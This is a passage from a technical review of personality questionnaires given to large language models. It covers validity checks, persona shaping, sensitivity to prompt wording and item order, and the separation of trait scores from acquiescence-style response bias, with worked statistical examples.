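High convergent correlations are not enough, because two inventories could agree on every trait by picking up one general quality, such as how likeable the character is. The researchers therefore arranged the correlations in a five-by-five grid, with the IPIP-NEO traits as rows and the BFI traits as columns. Each convergent correlation, on the diagonal, should be the strongest in its row and column. To pass, a model's convergent correlations had to exceed the absolute values of the discriminant correlations, which are off the diagonal, by at least .40 on average.

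GPT-3.5 Turbo failed this check despite a convergent correlation of .84, because its scores for different traits also correlated, at .55. GPT-4o and the three larger Flan-PaLM models passed, and Mixtral 8x7B Instruct just reached the .40 threshold. Llama 2-Chat 70B and GPT-4o mini are borderline because their values are .42 and .43 in the detailed results but .39 and .38 in the paper's summary table. The threshold is a convention that the researchers took from a guide to describing the strength of correlations and applied to a difference between correlations.

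Even in the best models, scores for different traits correlated at about .40 on average, while the Big Five correlate only weakly in people. The inventories therefore partly measured something common to several traits, possibly a general tendency to give flattering answers.

### Correlations with other questionnaires

To test criterion validity, the researchers used 11 scales from four additional questionnaires on mood, aggression, values and creativity. They chose scales that correlate with a Big Five trait in people. Extraverted people report more positive mood, neurotic people report more negative mood, and agreeable people report less aggression. Open people are more likely to see themselves as creative, and conscientious people tend to value achievement, conformity and security.

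The larger instruction-tuned models mostly reproduced these relationships. For Flan-PaLM 540B, conscientiousness correlated at .74 with valuing achievement, .73 with conformity and .59 with security. Openness correlated with creativity at .59 to .84 in the larger tuned PaLM and Llama models. Size mattered less consistently than in the earlier checks, and Llama 2-Chat 7B did better than the larger Llama 2-Chat models on conscientiousness and achievement.

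A scale passed if its correlation matched or exceeded the human one. This rule is lenient, since a correlation far above the human level might mean that a model's answers follow a stereotype more rigidly than real people's do. All 11 scales also rely on self-report. If a description mentions depression and anxiety, a model that interprets it correctly will give high ratings to both neuroticism items and questions about negative mood. The resulting correlation shows that the model links related concepts, but it doesn't involve any behaviour outside a questionnaire. Serapio-García and colleagues recognised this problem, which psychologists call common method bias, and added a writing task to address it.

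### Setting a trait to one of nine levels

The writing task builds on a second experiment, in which the researchers tried to set each trait to a chosen level, which they call shaping. They used 104 adjectives, such as "silent" and "talkative" for extraversion, based on Goldberg's list of 70 pairs of opposite adjectives. Qualifiers such as "a bit" and "extremely" create nine levels, from "extremely silent" through "neither silent nor talkative" to "extremely talkative". Each prompt combines all the adjectives for one trait at one level with one of the 50 descriptions. The researchers gave the full IPIP-NEO to each of the resulting 2,250 profiles (five traits × nine levels × 50 descriptions).

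The scores closely matched the trait levels requested in the prompts. In 11 of the 12 models tested, the average rank correlation between requested level and score was at least .80. GPT-4o's median extraversion score ranged from 1.02 at the lowest requested level to 4.90 at the highest, which is nearly the whole scale. Scores for traits the prompt did not mention stayed fairly stable, though conscientiousness and neuroticism changed more than the others.

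A rank correlation only shows whether the levels come out in the right order. For extraversion, Mistral 7B Instruct had a respectable rank correlation of .80, but its median score rose only from 2.32 to 3.10, so the "extremely" extraverted characters scored barely above the middle of the scale.

Setting all five traits at once was harder than setting one at a time. The researchers tested all 32 combinations of extremely low and extremely high levels. The average distance between low and high scores fell from 3.67 points to 2.53 for Flan-PaLM 540B, and to 0.98 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. A designer who wants a character with a complete profile should therefore test the whole profile, not just each trait separately.

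### From questionnaire scores to Facebook posts

In the writing task, Flan-PaLM 540B, Llama 2-Chat 70B, Mixtral 8x7B Instruct and GPT-4o wrote Facebook status updates for the same 2,250 profiles. The prompt gave the adjectives and the description and asked for updates "as this person", on topics including work, family and free time. The researchers then ran the posts through Apply Magic Sauce, a program trained on real people's status updates to estimate Big Five traits from text.

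The questionnaire scores correlated at .67 on average with the traits that the program estimated from the posts. The corresponding figure for people, which Serapio-García and colleagues take from earlier research, is .38. Questionnaire scores therefore account for about 45 per cent of the variance in the traits estimated from the models' posts, and about 14 per cent for people.

The comparison with people is less favourable to the tests than it looks. People in such research write whatever they like, while the models had instructions to make their posts reflect the character. Some of the simulated characters are also more extreme than almost any real person, which raises the correlation. If people's questionnaire scores were 2.2 times as spread out and nothing else changed, their correlation of .38 would rise to .67. The actual difference in spread is probably smaller, because each trait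 is manipulated in only a fifth of the profiles.

A more basic difficulty is that the same adjectives and description shape both the questionnaire answers and the posts. For GPT-4o, the requested level correlated at about .97 with the questionnaire score and at about .82 with the trait estimated from the posts. If the two measures share only the prompt, they should correlate at roughly the product of these numbers, .79. The same calculation gives .65 for Flan-PaLM 540B, .73 for Mixtral and .74 for Llama 2-Chat 70B. The four predictions average .73, and the observed correlation averaged .67. The comparison is rough, because the predictions use rank correlations over the 450 profiles that target each trait, while the .67 covers all 2,250. Still, the prompt alone seems enough to explain the observed correlation.

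A stricter test would compare only profiles with the same requested level of extraversion and check whether those with higher test scores also produce more extraverted posts. Even then, the biographical descriptions would influence both the scores and the posts. Ruling out the prompt as an explanation would require comparing repeated runs of an identical prompt, or different models given the same prompt.

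### What this implies about a default model

The same difficulty affects the validity coefficients, as a little algebra shows. Let *t* be the trait level that a profile *p* implies, for example how sociable the described character is. The scores on the two inventories can then be written as

$$X_p = m_X + a\,t_p + e_p \qquad\qquad Y_p = m_Y + b\,t_p + f_p$$

where *m* is the level the model tends towards whatever the profile, *a* and *b* are how strongly the scores respond to the profile, and *e* and *f* are unrelated errors. The correlation between the inventories is

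$$r = \frac{ab\,\mathrm{Var}(t)}{\sqrt{\left(a^2\,\mathrm{Var}(t)+\mathrm{Var}(e)\right)\left(b^2\,\mathrm{Var}(t)+\mathrm{Var}(f)\right)}}$$

The model's own level, *m*, does not appear in this formula, so one model could average 2.5 on extraversion and another 4.0, and both could have a convergent correlation of .90. Without a persona, *t* does not vary and the formula gives zero. A coefficient of .90 is therefore good evidence that a model portrays a described character consistently across two inventories, but little evidence about the default model.

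The average scores are more informative about the models. All 18 models received the same 1,250 profiles, so the profiles cannot explain why one model's average was higher than another's. But the two inventories agreed less well on these averages. As Flan-PaLM grew from 8 to 62 and then 540 billion parameters, its median agreeableness on the BFI rose from 3.33 to 3.67 and then 3.89. On the IPIP-NEO, only extraversion and conscientiousness rose noticeably. Whether the larger model was more agreeable therefore depended on the inventory, even though the two inventories gave very similar results for which characters were agreeable. Three versions of one model are weak evidence, and a proper test has to include many models and treat each as one respondent.

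### What the researchers claim

Serapio-García and colleagues call the personality they measure "synthetic", and their main conclusion is only that measurements of some models are reliable and valid under specific prompting configurations. They also note that validity improved along with reading comprehension and reasoning, and they suspect that the same abilities explain both. This fits the interpretation that the study mainly measures how well a model understands and plays a character.

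Elsewhere they go further and propose using the method to predict toxic behaviour across a broad range of tasks before a model is released. Their evidence comes from a single writing task in which the prompt specified the character, so it doesn't support this yet. In Cambridge Judge Business School's *Personality test shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* (2025), co-first author Gregory Serapio-García is more cautious, warning that a chatbot can describe itself as very agreeable and still "behave aggressively when carrying out real-world tasks with the same prompts". Later experiments have found persona prompts that change a model's answers much more than its conduct.

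The paper states several other limits. The researchers used only English-language tests, and the models were trained mostly on Western European and North American data. The writing task involved no back-and-forth. The models chose among fixed options, which may be less realistic than letting them write an answer.

The researchers also doubted that their simulated profiles were suitable for factor analysis, because reusing the same descriptions with different instructions does not produce the random differences found between people, but they ran one as an exploration. In Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o, over 72 per cent of the IPIP-NEO items fell on the expected factor, compared with under 45 per cent in Llama 2-Chat 7B and Mixtral 8x7B Instruct. Mixtral had passed the convergent and criterion checks, so a model can pass both even when more than half of its items don't group as expected.

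### Inventories as a check on assigned characters

The objection about prompts is much weaker when researchers use an inventory only to check whether a model has taken on an assigned character.

In *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?*, Bin Tareaf (2026) used the IPIP-NEO-120 in this way before running 991 simulations of online societies, each with a hundred characters discussing politics. To pass, a model had to reach a rank correlation of at least .60 between intended and measured trait levels. The main model, Llama-3.1-8B, averaged .93. Another model reached .96 for agreeableness, but its most agreeable characters scored only 0.71 points above its least agreeable ones. In the simulations, changing the mix of personalities had far less effect with this model than with those that passed.

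Bin Tareaf therefore added a second requirement, a difference of at least one point between the highest and lowest levels. This rule was set after the results were in, and only one model failed it, so it needs testing elsewhere, but Mistral 7B Instruct had the same weakness in the earlier shaping experiment. When models did adopt the characters, the characters affected their behavior. In the main model's baseline society, 72 of 435 replies went to someone on the opposite side of an issue, compared with 25 of 598 in a society with high agreeableness. Still, Bin Tareaf does not treat the questionnaire as proof that a character lasts through a long interaction.

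Cho and colleagues tested their FATE-5 modules, which give a model a chosen Big Five profile, on two inventories they had kept out of training, the BFI-2 and the Ten Item Personality Inventory. On a scale from 0 to 100, the recovered profiles were typically off by 8.9 to 12.4 points, depending on the model. Always guessing 50 would give an error of about 28.9 points.

In another test, two simulated speakers with random profiles talked for ten turns about a topic such as a disagreement with a friend, and judges decided which showed more of a given trait. Guessing would be right half the time. The table compares FATE-5 on Llama-3-8B with ordinary prompting and with activation steering, which adds trait-related values to the model's internal computations. The questionnaire correlation is between the intended trait levels and those recovered from conversationally phrased questions.

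| Method | Questionnaire correlation | Questionnaire error | Correct, AI judges | Correct, human judges | Naturalness, human judges (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | .93 | 20.7 | 63.7% | 73.3% | 74.4 |
| Steering | .45 | 28.8 | 77.3% | 78.5% | 20.2 |
| FATE-5 | .99 | 10.5 | 75.3% | 78.7% | 67.8 |

Steering barely worked when measured by the questionnaire, with an error no better than always guessing 50. Yet both groups of judges recognised the steered characters about as often as those from FATE-5. The steered dialogues were very unnatural, which may have made the traits easier to spot, but a researcher using only an inventory would have concluded that the method had failed.

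The opposite mistake is also possible. With OLMo-2-13B, prompting produced a correlation of .94 when the model answered in single digits, but the AI judges picked the right speaker only 51.3 per cent of the time. That percentage comes from 100 dialogues and could be off by several points, but it is hard to reconcile with so high a correlation.

However, questionnaire answers and conversation are partly connected. When Cho and colleagues left the questionnaire items out of the training for Llama-3-8B, the AI judges' accuracy fell from 75.3 to 51.3 per cent. Learning to answer the items had evidently helped the model express the traits in dialogue. This result comes from training on both together, so it doesn't show that an inventory can verify a character in a model without such training.

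Both studies used open models with at most 32 billion parameters, so the error rates may differ in larger models. It makes sense to check a persona prompt with an inventory whose wording does not appear in the prompt or the training data, and to report the distance between low and high levels in points as well as the correlation. Judges who don't know the intended profile should also read a sample of conversations. If they can't tell the characters apart, the questionnaire result should not count as a success.

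## Checking whether scores survive changes of wording, order and conversation

Even when a model is tested without an assigned character, its score depends partly on the tester's choice of instruction, option labels, order and language. A different reasonable choice might have produced a different score.

*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of reliability. Test-retest reliability is consistency across separate runs of the same prompt with the same settings. Parallel-forms reliability is consistency across prompts with the same meaning but different wording. Retests are still needed at a temperature of 0, because tiny rounding differences in the computation and unannounced model updates can change an answer.

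A thorough tester would run eight checks:

| Check | What to change | Practical point |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs | Nothing | Repeat on a later day too, to catch model updates |
| Equivalent prompts | Instruction, option labels, position of the statement | Change one part at a time |
| Reversed options | Which end of the scale comes first | Adjust the scoring to match |
| Paraphrased items | Wording of the statements | Have a person check that the meaning is the same |
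| Shuffled items | Order of the statements | Needed only if items share a context |
| Conversation history | No history, earlier items, or an unrelated chat | Include the condition closest to real use |
| Language | A published translation of the inventory | Compare models within each language first |
| API against chat interface | How the tester reaches the model | Chat interfaces may add memory and custom instructions |

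(An API, or application programming interface, lets a program send requests to the model directly.)

### Early tests of prompts and option order

Gupta, Song and Anumanchipalli (2023), in *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality*, gave the IPIP-NEO-300 to ChatGPT and three Llama 2 chat models. They took their prompts from three earlier studies. One lists lettered options, one lists numbered options before the statement, and one simply asks for a number from 1 (agree) to 5 (disagree). The researchers then reversed the scale in each prompt. They kept the temperature at 0.01, so random sampling had almost no effect. These are some of the average scores:

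| Prompt | ChatGPT, openness | ChatGPT, neuroticism | Llama 2 70B, openness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lettered options | 4.48 | 4.27 | 4.29 |
| Numbered options | 3.32 | 3.20 | 3.11 |
| Number only | 2.57 | 2.52 | 3.90 |
| Lettered, reversed | 4.03 | 4.02 | 4.40 |
| Numbered, reversed | 3.68 | 3.75 | 3.36 |
| Number only, reversed | 3.60 | 3.55 | 3.37 |

ChatGPT looks slightly more open than Llama 2 70B with lettered options, but 1.33 points less open with the number-only prompt. The researchers made 30 comparisons between pairs of prompts for each model, and found statistically significant differences in 29 of them for ChatGPT and in 19 to 26 for the Llama models. Reversing the options makes no difference in people, according to the studies that Gupta and colleagues cite.

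The prompts are not perfectly equivalent, however. The numbered prompt begins "Now I will briefly describe some people", which doesn't fit an item like "Dislike changes". Each prompt also differs from the others in several ways at once, so we can't tell from the experiment which difference mattered.

ChatGPT's scores for neuroticism, openness and the other traits rose and fell together, which looks more like a general shift towards higher or lower ratings than a change of personality. With reversed letters, Llama 2 13B scored exactly 4.0 on neuroticism with a standard deviation of zero across 60 items. That is hard to explain unless the researchers averaged the ratings without recoding the reverse-keyed items. If they did, the experiment shows how strongly a prompt affects a model's general level of agreement, but it provides much less evidence about the traits.

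Song, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Have Large Language Models Developed a Personality?*, had already proposed that a test result should count only if it holds when the order of the answer options is reversed. They gave about 1,000 MPI items to five base models with 1.5 to 30 billion parameters. No model passed when the options were labelled with letters. OPT-13B's neuroticism score, for example, fell from 3.55 to 2.38 after the reversal.

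Without the letters, reversing the options changed almost nothing, but only because the models gave nearly the same answer whatever the item. Four of the five chose "very accurate" every time, and the fifth chose "very inaccurate" for 99.8 per cent of items. Constant agreement gave an openness score of 3.38, close to the human average of 3.44. When Song and colleagues left the statement blank, the models still favoured the same option. The researchers tried to correct for this by dividing each option's probability by its probability in the blank prompt. This made the answers more varied, but also sensitive to order again.

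Base models this old have little relevance to current chatbots, but the blank statement is still a useful check because it takes only one extra request per prompt version. A score that stays the same after reversal is informative only if the model also answers different items differently.

*Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models* (2023) reported a more favourable result after testing GPT-3.5 Turbo and three other models on the BFI in 2,500 settings. According to the survey *Humanizing LLMs* (2025), the settings varied the instructions, items, language, option labels and order. Nearly all of GPT-3.5 Turbo's outliers came from settings that combined numeral labels, a descending scale and either Arabic or Chinese. *Who is ChatGPT?* (2023) calls the reliability of OpenAI's GPT models in this work robust.

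The two conclusions about OpenAI's models conflict less than they seem to, because the studies used different standards. Gupta and colleagues counted any statistically detectable difference as a failure. The study with 2,500 settings plotted its results against the space of all possible BFI profiles, from all 1s to all 5s. Scores can stay within a small part of that space and still vary by more than the difference between two chatbots.

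### Which part of the prompt matters

Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026), in *The Unsampled Truth*, varied each part of the prompt separately. Their five personas included a 28-year-old DIY enthusiast who likes yoga and street photography. They used five versions each of the persona description, the instruction, the item and the option labels, which makes 625 prompts for each combination of persona and item. The option labels included ordinary digits and "x1" to "x5". Thirteen open models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters answered the BFI and the Short Dark Triad, a 27-item inventory of Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. The researchers recorded the probability of each option instead of a single answer.

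They compared two sets of probabilities using the Wasserstein distance, which is the average number of scale points the probability has to move to turn one set into the other. If the model is certain to answer "3" under one prompt and "4" under a second, the distance is 1. If the second prompt instead splits the probability evenly between "3" and "4", the distance is 0.5.

On the BFI, answers to prompts with the same meaning differed on average by 0.50 points (Ministral-3-3B) to 1.05 points (Qwen3-0.6B), depending on the model. In most models, changing the instruction or the option labels shifted the answers more than paraphrasing the item or the persona. So a tester with little time should start by varying the instruction and the labels. Larger models were more stable in the Llama and Qwen families, but not in the Ministral and Gemma families.

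Schwager and colleagues also calculated an artefact share, the proportion of the explained variation that comes from the four parts of the prompt that shouldn't matter rather than from the choice of persona. It exceeded 50 per cent for many items, and for some even in the 14-billion-parameter models. This is less damning than it sounds, because the share combines four components and would be 80 per cent if each had the same influence as the persona. The researchers acknowledge that the persona descriptions may also contain too little information about the Big Five to produce clear differences. They didn't reverse the order of the options or test any large commercial models.

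### Item order, model size and reasoning

*Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, AAAI 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on item order. The researchers tested 29 models, 23 of them in the main comparisons, on the BFI and the Short Dark Triad. Each model answered the items one by one in a single conversation, with its earlier answers in context. The researchers repeated this with 250 random orders at temperature 0, so that little except the order could change a rating, and calculated the standard deviation of each item's rating across the runs.

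Larger models varied less, but even those with more than 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3. This is modest for one item, since an item that gets a 4 in nine orders out of ten and a 5 in the tenth has a standard deviation of exactly 0.3. The effect on a trait score depends on whether its items vary together. The average of the eight extraversion items has a standard deviation of about 0.11 (0.3/√8) if the items vary independently, but 0.3 if a particular order pushes all eight in the same direction.

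Tosato and colleagues also had a model write 100 paraphrases of each item, and two of the researchers checked and improved them. Paraphrasing caused significantly greater variation than shuffling in the four largest models, but not in the 19 with fewer than 50 billion parameters. This may be because larger models respond to small differences in meaning. For example, "Has a lot to say" and "Is often chatting" are both paraphrases of "Is talkative", but a person could reasonably rate them differently.

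Items that assume a human life don't seem to cause the instability. When the researchers rewrote such items for language models, for example changing "Is depressed, blue" to "Focuses on negative aspects", the answers varied about as much as before.

Ratings varied more when the Qwen3, DeepSeek and Claude models reasoned before answering, and when OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models used higher reasoning effort. Yet most of the GPT-OSS and Qwen3 models also assigned a higher probability to the rating they gave. Tosato and colleagues suggest that a model produces different justifications in different runs, and that these lead to different ratings. Random sampling may also contribute, because the comparison used a temperature of 0.6 and a long chain of reasoning gives sampling many more chances to change the outcome than a single digit does. Either way, if a model has reasoned first, a high probability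 for the final digit is not evidence of a stable answer.

Tosato and colleagues conclude that current models may lack the architectural foundations for consistent behaviour. This conclusion goes well beyond their data, which consist of questionnaire answers, and they list the reliance on self-report as a limitation.

### What came earlier in the conversation

Tosato and colleagues compared asking items in one continuing conversation with asking them in fresh contexts. A shared conversation made the ratings of smaller models much more variable, but those of the four larger models less so. The paper gives p-values below .001 for both groups. With only four models, the test used can't produce a two-sided p-value below .125, so the calculation must have counted individual items rather than models. The result is therefore solid for those four models, but it may not apply to other large ones.

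The earlier conversation can also be unrelated to the questionnaire. In *Stick to your Role!* (2024), models played characters who talked about various topics and then filled in a questionnaire about personal values. The researchers checked whether characters who scored higher than others after one topic also did so after another. The Mixtral, Mistral, Qwen and GPT-3.5 models were more stable than Llama 2 and Phi, but all were less stable than people. These models are old, and values are not Big Five traits, but the design would work equally well with the BFI.

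More recent work has found that self-reports are very stable within a conversation. In *Stable Personas* (2026), the average self-report scores of models with assigned personas rose by at most 0.20 points between the 6th and the 18th turn. But observers' ratings of the most intense personas fell by 2.7 to 4.0 points over the same conversations, so a model's behaviour can change even when its questionnaire scores barely do.

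### Repeated runs of one prompt

Several studies find that a model's profile is stable when the prompt stays the same. Shao and colleagues gave their seven questionnaires to each of nine models five times in English and five times in Chinese. Repeated runs agreed closely for most models. GPT-5.4 and its smaller version, GPT-5.4-mini, gave some of the steadiest answers, while Kimi-K2's varied more. The answers also contained something specific to each model. Two runs of the same model differed much less than runs of different models. Classifiers trained on four runs identified the models in the remaining run 81 to 83 per cent of the time from the ratings alone, more often than they could from the missing answers.

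*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found even higher stability with an inventory written for language models. Correlations across runs were at least .965 for all five factors. According to the paper, these correlations measure only how consistently the same 25 models answered and don't show that the factors would hold for other models.

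Scores can be this stable even when individual answers are not. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026), 50 models rated three items twice with identical prompts, and the two ratings matched in only 70.5 per cent of cases. Another 35 items appeared in more than one questionnaire with the same answer scale. When the researchers averaged each model's answers to these items, the two sets of averages correlated at .915. Random variation in single answers largely cancels out in an average, which is a good reason not to draw conclusions from one item.

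Stability also depends on what a questionnaire measures. Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues (2026), in *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?*, gave 22 models 11 inventories in Russian, with three runs at each temperature setting. Scores on two personality inventories, the BFI-2 and the 16PF, were very stable, while scores on anxiety and depression scales varied most. The researchers measured variation as a percentage of the average score, which can exaggerate the difference. For example, a standard deviation of 2 points is 3 per cent of an average of 60, but 100 per cent of an average of 2. Some of the largest percentages came from scales with very low averages.

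*A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) found that scores varied widely across repeated measurements and that item wording had large effects. The studies that found stable scores leave open how much wording matters. Fedorinina and colleagues used a single prompt, chosen because it produced the fewest refusals and the most valid answers. Shao and colleagues calculated their retest correlations across items or traits within each model, so a model that always endorses kindness and rejects cruelty will get a high correlation even if its extraversion ratings change from run to run.

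Shao and colleagues tried a second prompt with the same meaning, and it changed both the ratings and the number of missing answers. The changes were small for the two GPT-5.4 models and larger for some others. They collected the first answers in April 2026 and the second in June, so model updates may account for part of the difference. They conclude that the profiles are "neither arbitrary prompt artefacts nor prompt invariant", which seems fair.

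### Language and the chat interface

In the study by Shao and colleagues, models tended to score higher on extraversion in Chinese than in English, and lower on agreeableness, emotional stability and openness. GPT-5.4's scores changed least, while those of the two Gemini models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2 changed more. Even so, the best classifier trained on English answers identified 78 per cent of the Chinese ones, and the best trained on Chinese answers identified 73 per cent of the English ones. Because the models left more items unanswered in English, a tester should compare the two languages only on items with valid answers in both.

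Chat interfaces add a further complication because they may remember the user. Fedorinina and colleagues asked 15 volunteers to fill in the 11 inventories and then have their usual chatbot do the same. Across 40 scales, each person's scores correlated with their chatbot's at between .44 and .88. These correlations may not be evidence that chatbots adapt to their users, because if most people and most chatbots score high on the same scales and low on others, a chatbot's profile will also correlate with a stranger's. Convincing evidence would be that chatbots resemble their own users more than they resemble the other fourteen volunteers.

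Memory is still a good reason to run these tests through an API. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* recommends using an API and notes that web interfaces typically don't let researchers fix the model version or settings. Researchers who want to describe the product people actually use need to test the interface separately, preferably from a new account with memory turned off.

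### Why a repeatable score can still move

A simple model of the score shows how results from repeated runs and reworded prompts fit together. For model *m*, prompt *p* and run *r*, let

$$y_{mpr} = \mu_m + \pi_p + \gamma_{mp} + \varepsilon_{mpr}$$

Here μ is the model's average level across reasonable prompts, π is how much a prompt raises or lowers every model's score, γ is the prompt's additional effect on this model, and ε is random variation between runs.

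Repeating one prompt shows only how large ε is. Near temperature 0, ε almost disappears and the score repeats almost exactly, however large π and γ are. A hundred runs of one prompt can therefore estimate μ + π + γ very precisely without isolating μ, which the tester wanted to measure.

If two models get the same prompts, π cancels out of the difference between their scores. The γ terms remain, and averaging them out requires more prompts.

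### Comparing two models before ranking them

Suppose a tester measures extraversion in three models with five versions of the prompt. These are invented scores, each averaged over 20 runs:

| Prompt version | Model A | Model B | Model C | A − B | A − C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lettered options | 4.1 | 3.7 | 3.8 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Numbered options | 3.6 | 3.8 | 3.3 | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| Reversed options | 3.9 | 3.3 | 3.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
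| Paraphrased items | 3.4 | 3.7 | 3.2 | −0.3 | 0.2 |
| New instruction | 4.0 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Average | 3.80 | 3.60 | 3.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

Model B scores higher than model A with two of the five prompts, but a tester who used only the lettered options would find A ahead by 0.4. If single runs have a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard error of that difference with 20 runs per model is 0.1 × √(2/20), or about 0.03, so A's lead would look certain.

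The better calculation uses the differences in the last two columns. The differences between A and B have a standard deviation of 0.42, so the standard error of their average is 0.42/√5, or 0.19. With five prompts, a 95 per cent confidence interval extends 2.78 standard errors either side of the average, from about −0.32 to 0.72. The interval includes zero, so the tester shouldn't rank A above B.

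A can be ranked above C with some confidence, because the interval for its average lead runs from 0.21 to 0.39. A's score ranges from 3.4 to 4.1 depending on the prompt, a spread more than twice that lead, but C's score moves in nearly the same way, so the differences between them have a standard deviation of only 0.07. If the tester had compared the lead with the spread of A's scores, the tester would have dismissed a consistent difference.

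The interval is calculated as if the five prompts were a random sample of reasonable ones, which is only roughly true, and five is a small sample. The tester should also choose the prompts before seeing any scores. Otherwise, in this example, someone who wanted B to come out ahead could report only the results for the numbered options.

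## Separating a trait from a habit of answering

In the last example, model A scored higher on extraversion than model C with all five prompts. This doesn't show that A is more extraverted, because A will also score higher if it tends to choose higher ratings than C regardless of the statement and most of the items are forward-keyed. Psychologists call such a tendency a response bias. The best-known form in people is acquiescence, a tendency to agree. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, gives the example that people may answer "Is the weather good?" differently from "Is the weather good or bad?"

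Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) separated response bias from the trait and found that the bias accounts for most of the difference between models on a standard inventory (*Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*).

### A rating as trait plus bias

Their equation for a single rating is

$$x_{ij} = m + k_j(\theta_i - m) + b_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

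Here *x* is respondent *i*'s rating of item *j*, *m* is the midpoint of the scale, θ is the respondent's trait level, *b* is the response bias and ε is noise. The keying *k* is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. A higher trait level therefore raises ratings of forward-keyed items and lowers ratings of reverse-keyed ones, while the bias shifts all ratings in the same direction.

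Averaging over many items removes most of the noise. Let *F* be the average rating of the forward-keyed items and *R* the average rating of the reverse-keyed items before recoding. Then

$$F = \theta + b \qquad\qquad R = 2m - \theta + b$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first removes the bias, and adding them removes the trait:

$$\hat\theta = m + \frac{F - R}{2} \qquad\qquad \hat b = \frac{F + R}{2} - m$$

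Suppose that on a scale from 1 to 5 a model averages 4.2 on forward-keyed extraversion items and 3.8 on reverse-keyed ones. It agrees that it is outgoing and, almost as strongly, that it is quiet. Half the difference between the averages is 0.2, which added to the scale's midpoint of 3 gives a trait estimate of 3.2. Half their sum is 4.0, which is 1.0 above the midpoint, so the bias toward agreeing is 1.0. A tester who used only the forward-keyed items would score the model at 4.2 and describe it as very sociable, while one who used only the reverse-keyed items would get a recoded score of 2.2 (6 − 3.8) and describe it as withdrawn.

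Ordinary scoring gives a result between these two, depending on the mix of items. If a proportion *p* of the items is reverse-keyed, the expected score is θ + (1 − 2*p*)*b*. With two reverse-keyed items in ten, as on the BFI's openness scale, a respondent with this trait level and bias would score 3.8. With equal numbers of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, the score would be 3.2. Giving the two half-scores equal weight also produces 3.2.

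The equation is a simplification because it ignores the rating limit of 5. It predicts a forward average of 5.5 for a respondent with a trait level of 4.5 and a bias of 1, but the average can't exceed 5. With a forward average of 5 and a reverse average of 2.5, the estimates would be 4.25 for the trait and 0.75 for the bias, both too low. A bias estimate also doesn't show why a model answers as it does. A model could answer "very inaccurate" to both "Talk to a lot of different people at parties" and "Avoid crowds" because it never goes to places where it could do either. The formula would give a strong negative bias, even though the model had considered the items' content.

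### Fifty-six models and 20,993 people

Meyer and colleagues gave the IPIP-NEO-300 to 56 instruction-tuned models. Forty-six were open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and ten were proprietary, including GPT-5.4 and Claude models. The researchers presented each item in a fresh context at temperature zero and compared the models' answers with archived answers from 20,993 people. Between 40 and 60 per cent of the items for each trait are reverse-keyed, so the inventory is well suited to separating a trait from a habit of answering.

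Their first test uses only the correlation between the two averages, *F* and *R*, across respondents. If trait and bias are independent, the covariance of *F* and *R* is the variance of the bias minus the variance of the trait. The correlation is therefore negative in a group that differs mainly in extraversion, because respondents who agree more with "outgoing" agree less with "quiet". If the group differs mainly in response bias, respondents who agree more with one word also agree more with the other, and the correlation is positive.

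| Trait | People | All 56 models | The 51 models whose answers varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | −.73 | +.73 | +.63 |
| Conscientiousness | −.74 | +.64 | +.57 |
| Extraversion | −.75 | +.81 | +.74 |
| Agreeableness | −.69 | +.61 | +.55 |
| Neuroticism | −.82 | +.68 | +.59 |

The signs are opposite for every trait. The last column leaves out the five models that gave the same answer to all 300 items, and the pattern doesn't change.

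The correlation also gives the bias's share of the systematic variance. With the noise averaged out, *F* and *R* each have a variance equal to the trait variance plus the bias variance, so for a correlation ρ the bias's share is (1 + ρ)/2. This share is 81 to 90 per cent for the models, depending on the trait, and 9 to 16 per cent for people. Without the five constant responders, the models' share is about 78 to 87 per cent.

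These shares describe differences between models. If all 56 were equally agreeable, the trait variance would be zero and the bias share 100 per cent, even though each trait estimate could be accurate. The result is therefore mainly a reason not to rank models by their scores, and a weaker reason to doubt claims about what they have in common. But most of the trait estimates in this group were near the midpoint, so there was little sign of a strong shared profile.

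Among the open models, larger ones had only slightly less bias. The correlation between the size of the bias and the logarithm of the parameter count was between −.14 and −.25, and it was not significant for any trait. With 46 models, a correlation has to reach about −.29 to be significant, so bias may still decrease modestly with size. The proprietary models had less bias than the open ones. Their bias matched the median person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness but was about twice as large on openness and extraversion.

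Meyer and colleagues also compare the models with the average of all the people, which is less biased than any model. That comparison favours people, because averaging thousands of them cancels out leanings in opposite directions. Comparing the models with the median person favours the models, because noise in one person's answers inflates the estimate of that person's bias.

### Why alpha can look excellent

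Response bias can also make a test look reliable. Suppose models that differ only in response bias take a ten-item test with five forward-keyed and five reverse-keyed items. After recoding, the 20 pairs of items with the same keying correlate positively, and the other 25 correlate negatively because recoding reversed one item in each pair. The average correlation is slightly below zero, so alpha is negative too. If all ten items are forward-keyed, all 45 pairs correlate positively and alpha can be high, even though the models still don't differ in the trait.

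Meyer and colleagues compared language models' answers on 29 instruments with those of 1,507 people who had completed them in an earlier study. The instruments were the five scales of the IPIP-NEO-300 and 24 measures of risk preference. The proportion of reverse-keyed items correlated with the average correlation between items at −0.95 in the models and −0.41 in people. Where few or no items were reverse-keyed, the models' alphas ranged from 0.85 to 0.96, which a tester would normally take as strong evidence of a coherent trait. On balanced instruments, the average correlation between the models' answers fell to around zero, while people's answers stayed consistent.

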